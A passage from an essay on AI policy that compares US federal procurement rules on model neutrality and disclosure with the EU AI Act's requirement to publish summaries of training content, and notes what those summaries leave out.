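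The United States uses government purchasing to influence how AI models answer, as Frazier's proposal would. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order doesn't prescribe training sources, and companies can comply by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and test results. Under December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office, agencies must include these requirements in their contracts.

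The order gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as its main example of an ideological dogma, so its standard of neutrality favours one side. A company that removed such ideas from its model would also be making a value judgement. The disclosure rule is easier to defend to people with different politics, because buyers can see what a developer chose and disagree with it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but it doesn't favor some sources over others. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers use the European Commission's template to list their main public datasets, describe any private, user or synthetic data, and name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies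 can name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

These summaries can show whether a model's web text came mainly from, say, news sites or forums. They don't have to include how many times the model trained on each source or at what stage, which Tice and colleagues found can matter more than quantity. If a company trained a model once on a huge forum and fifty times on a short handbook at the end of training, the forum would still be more prominent in the summary.
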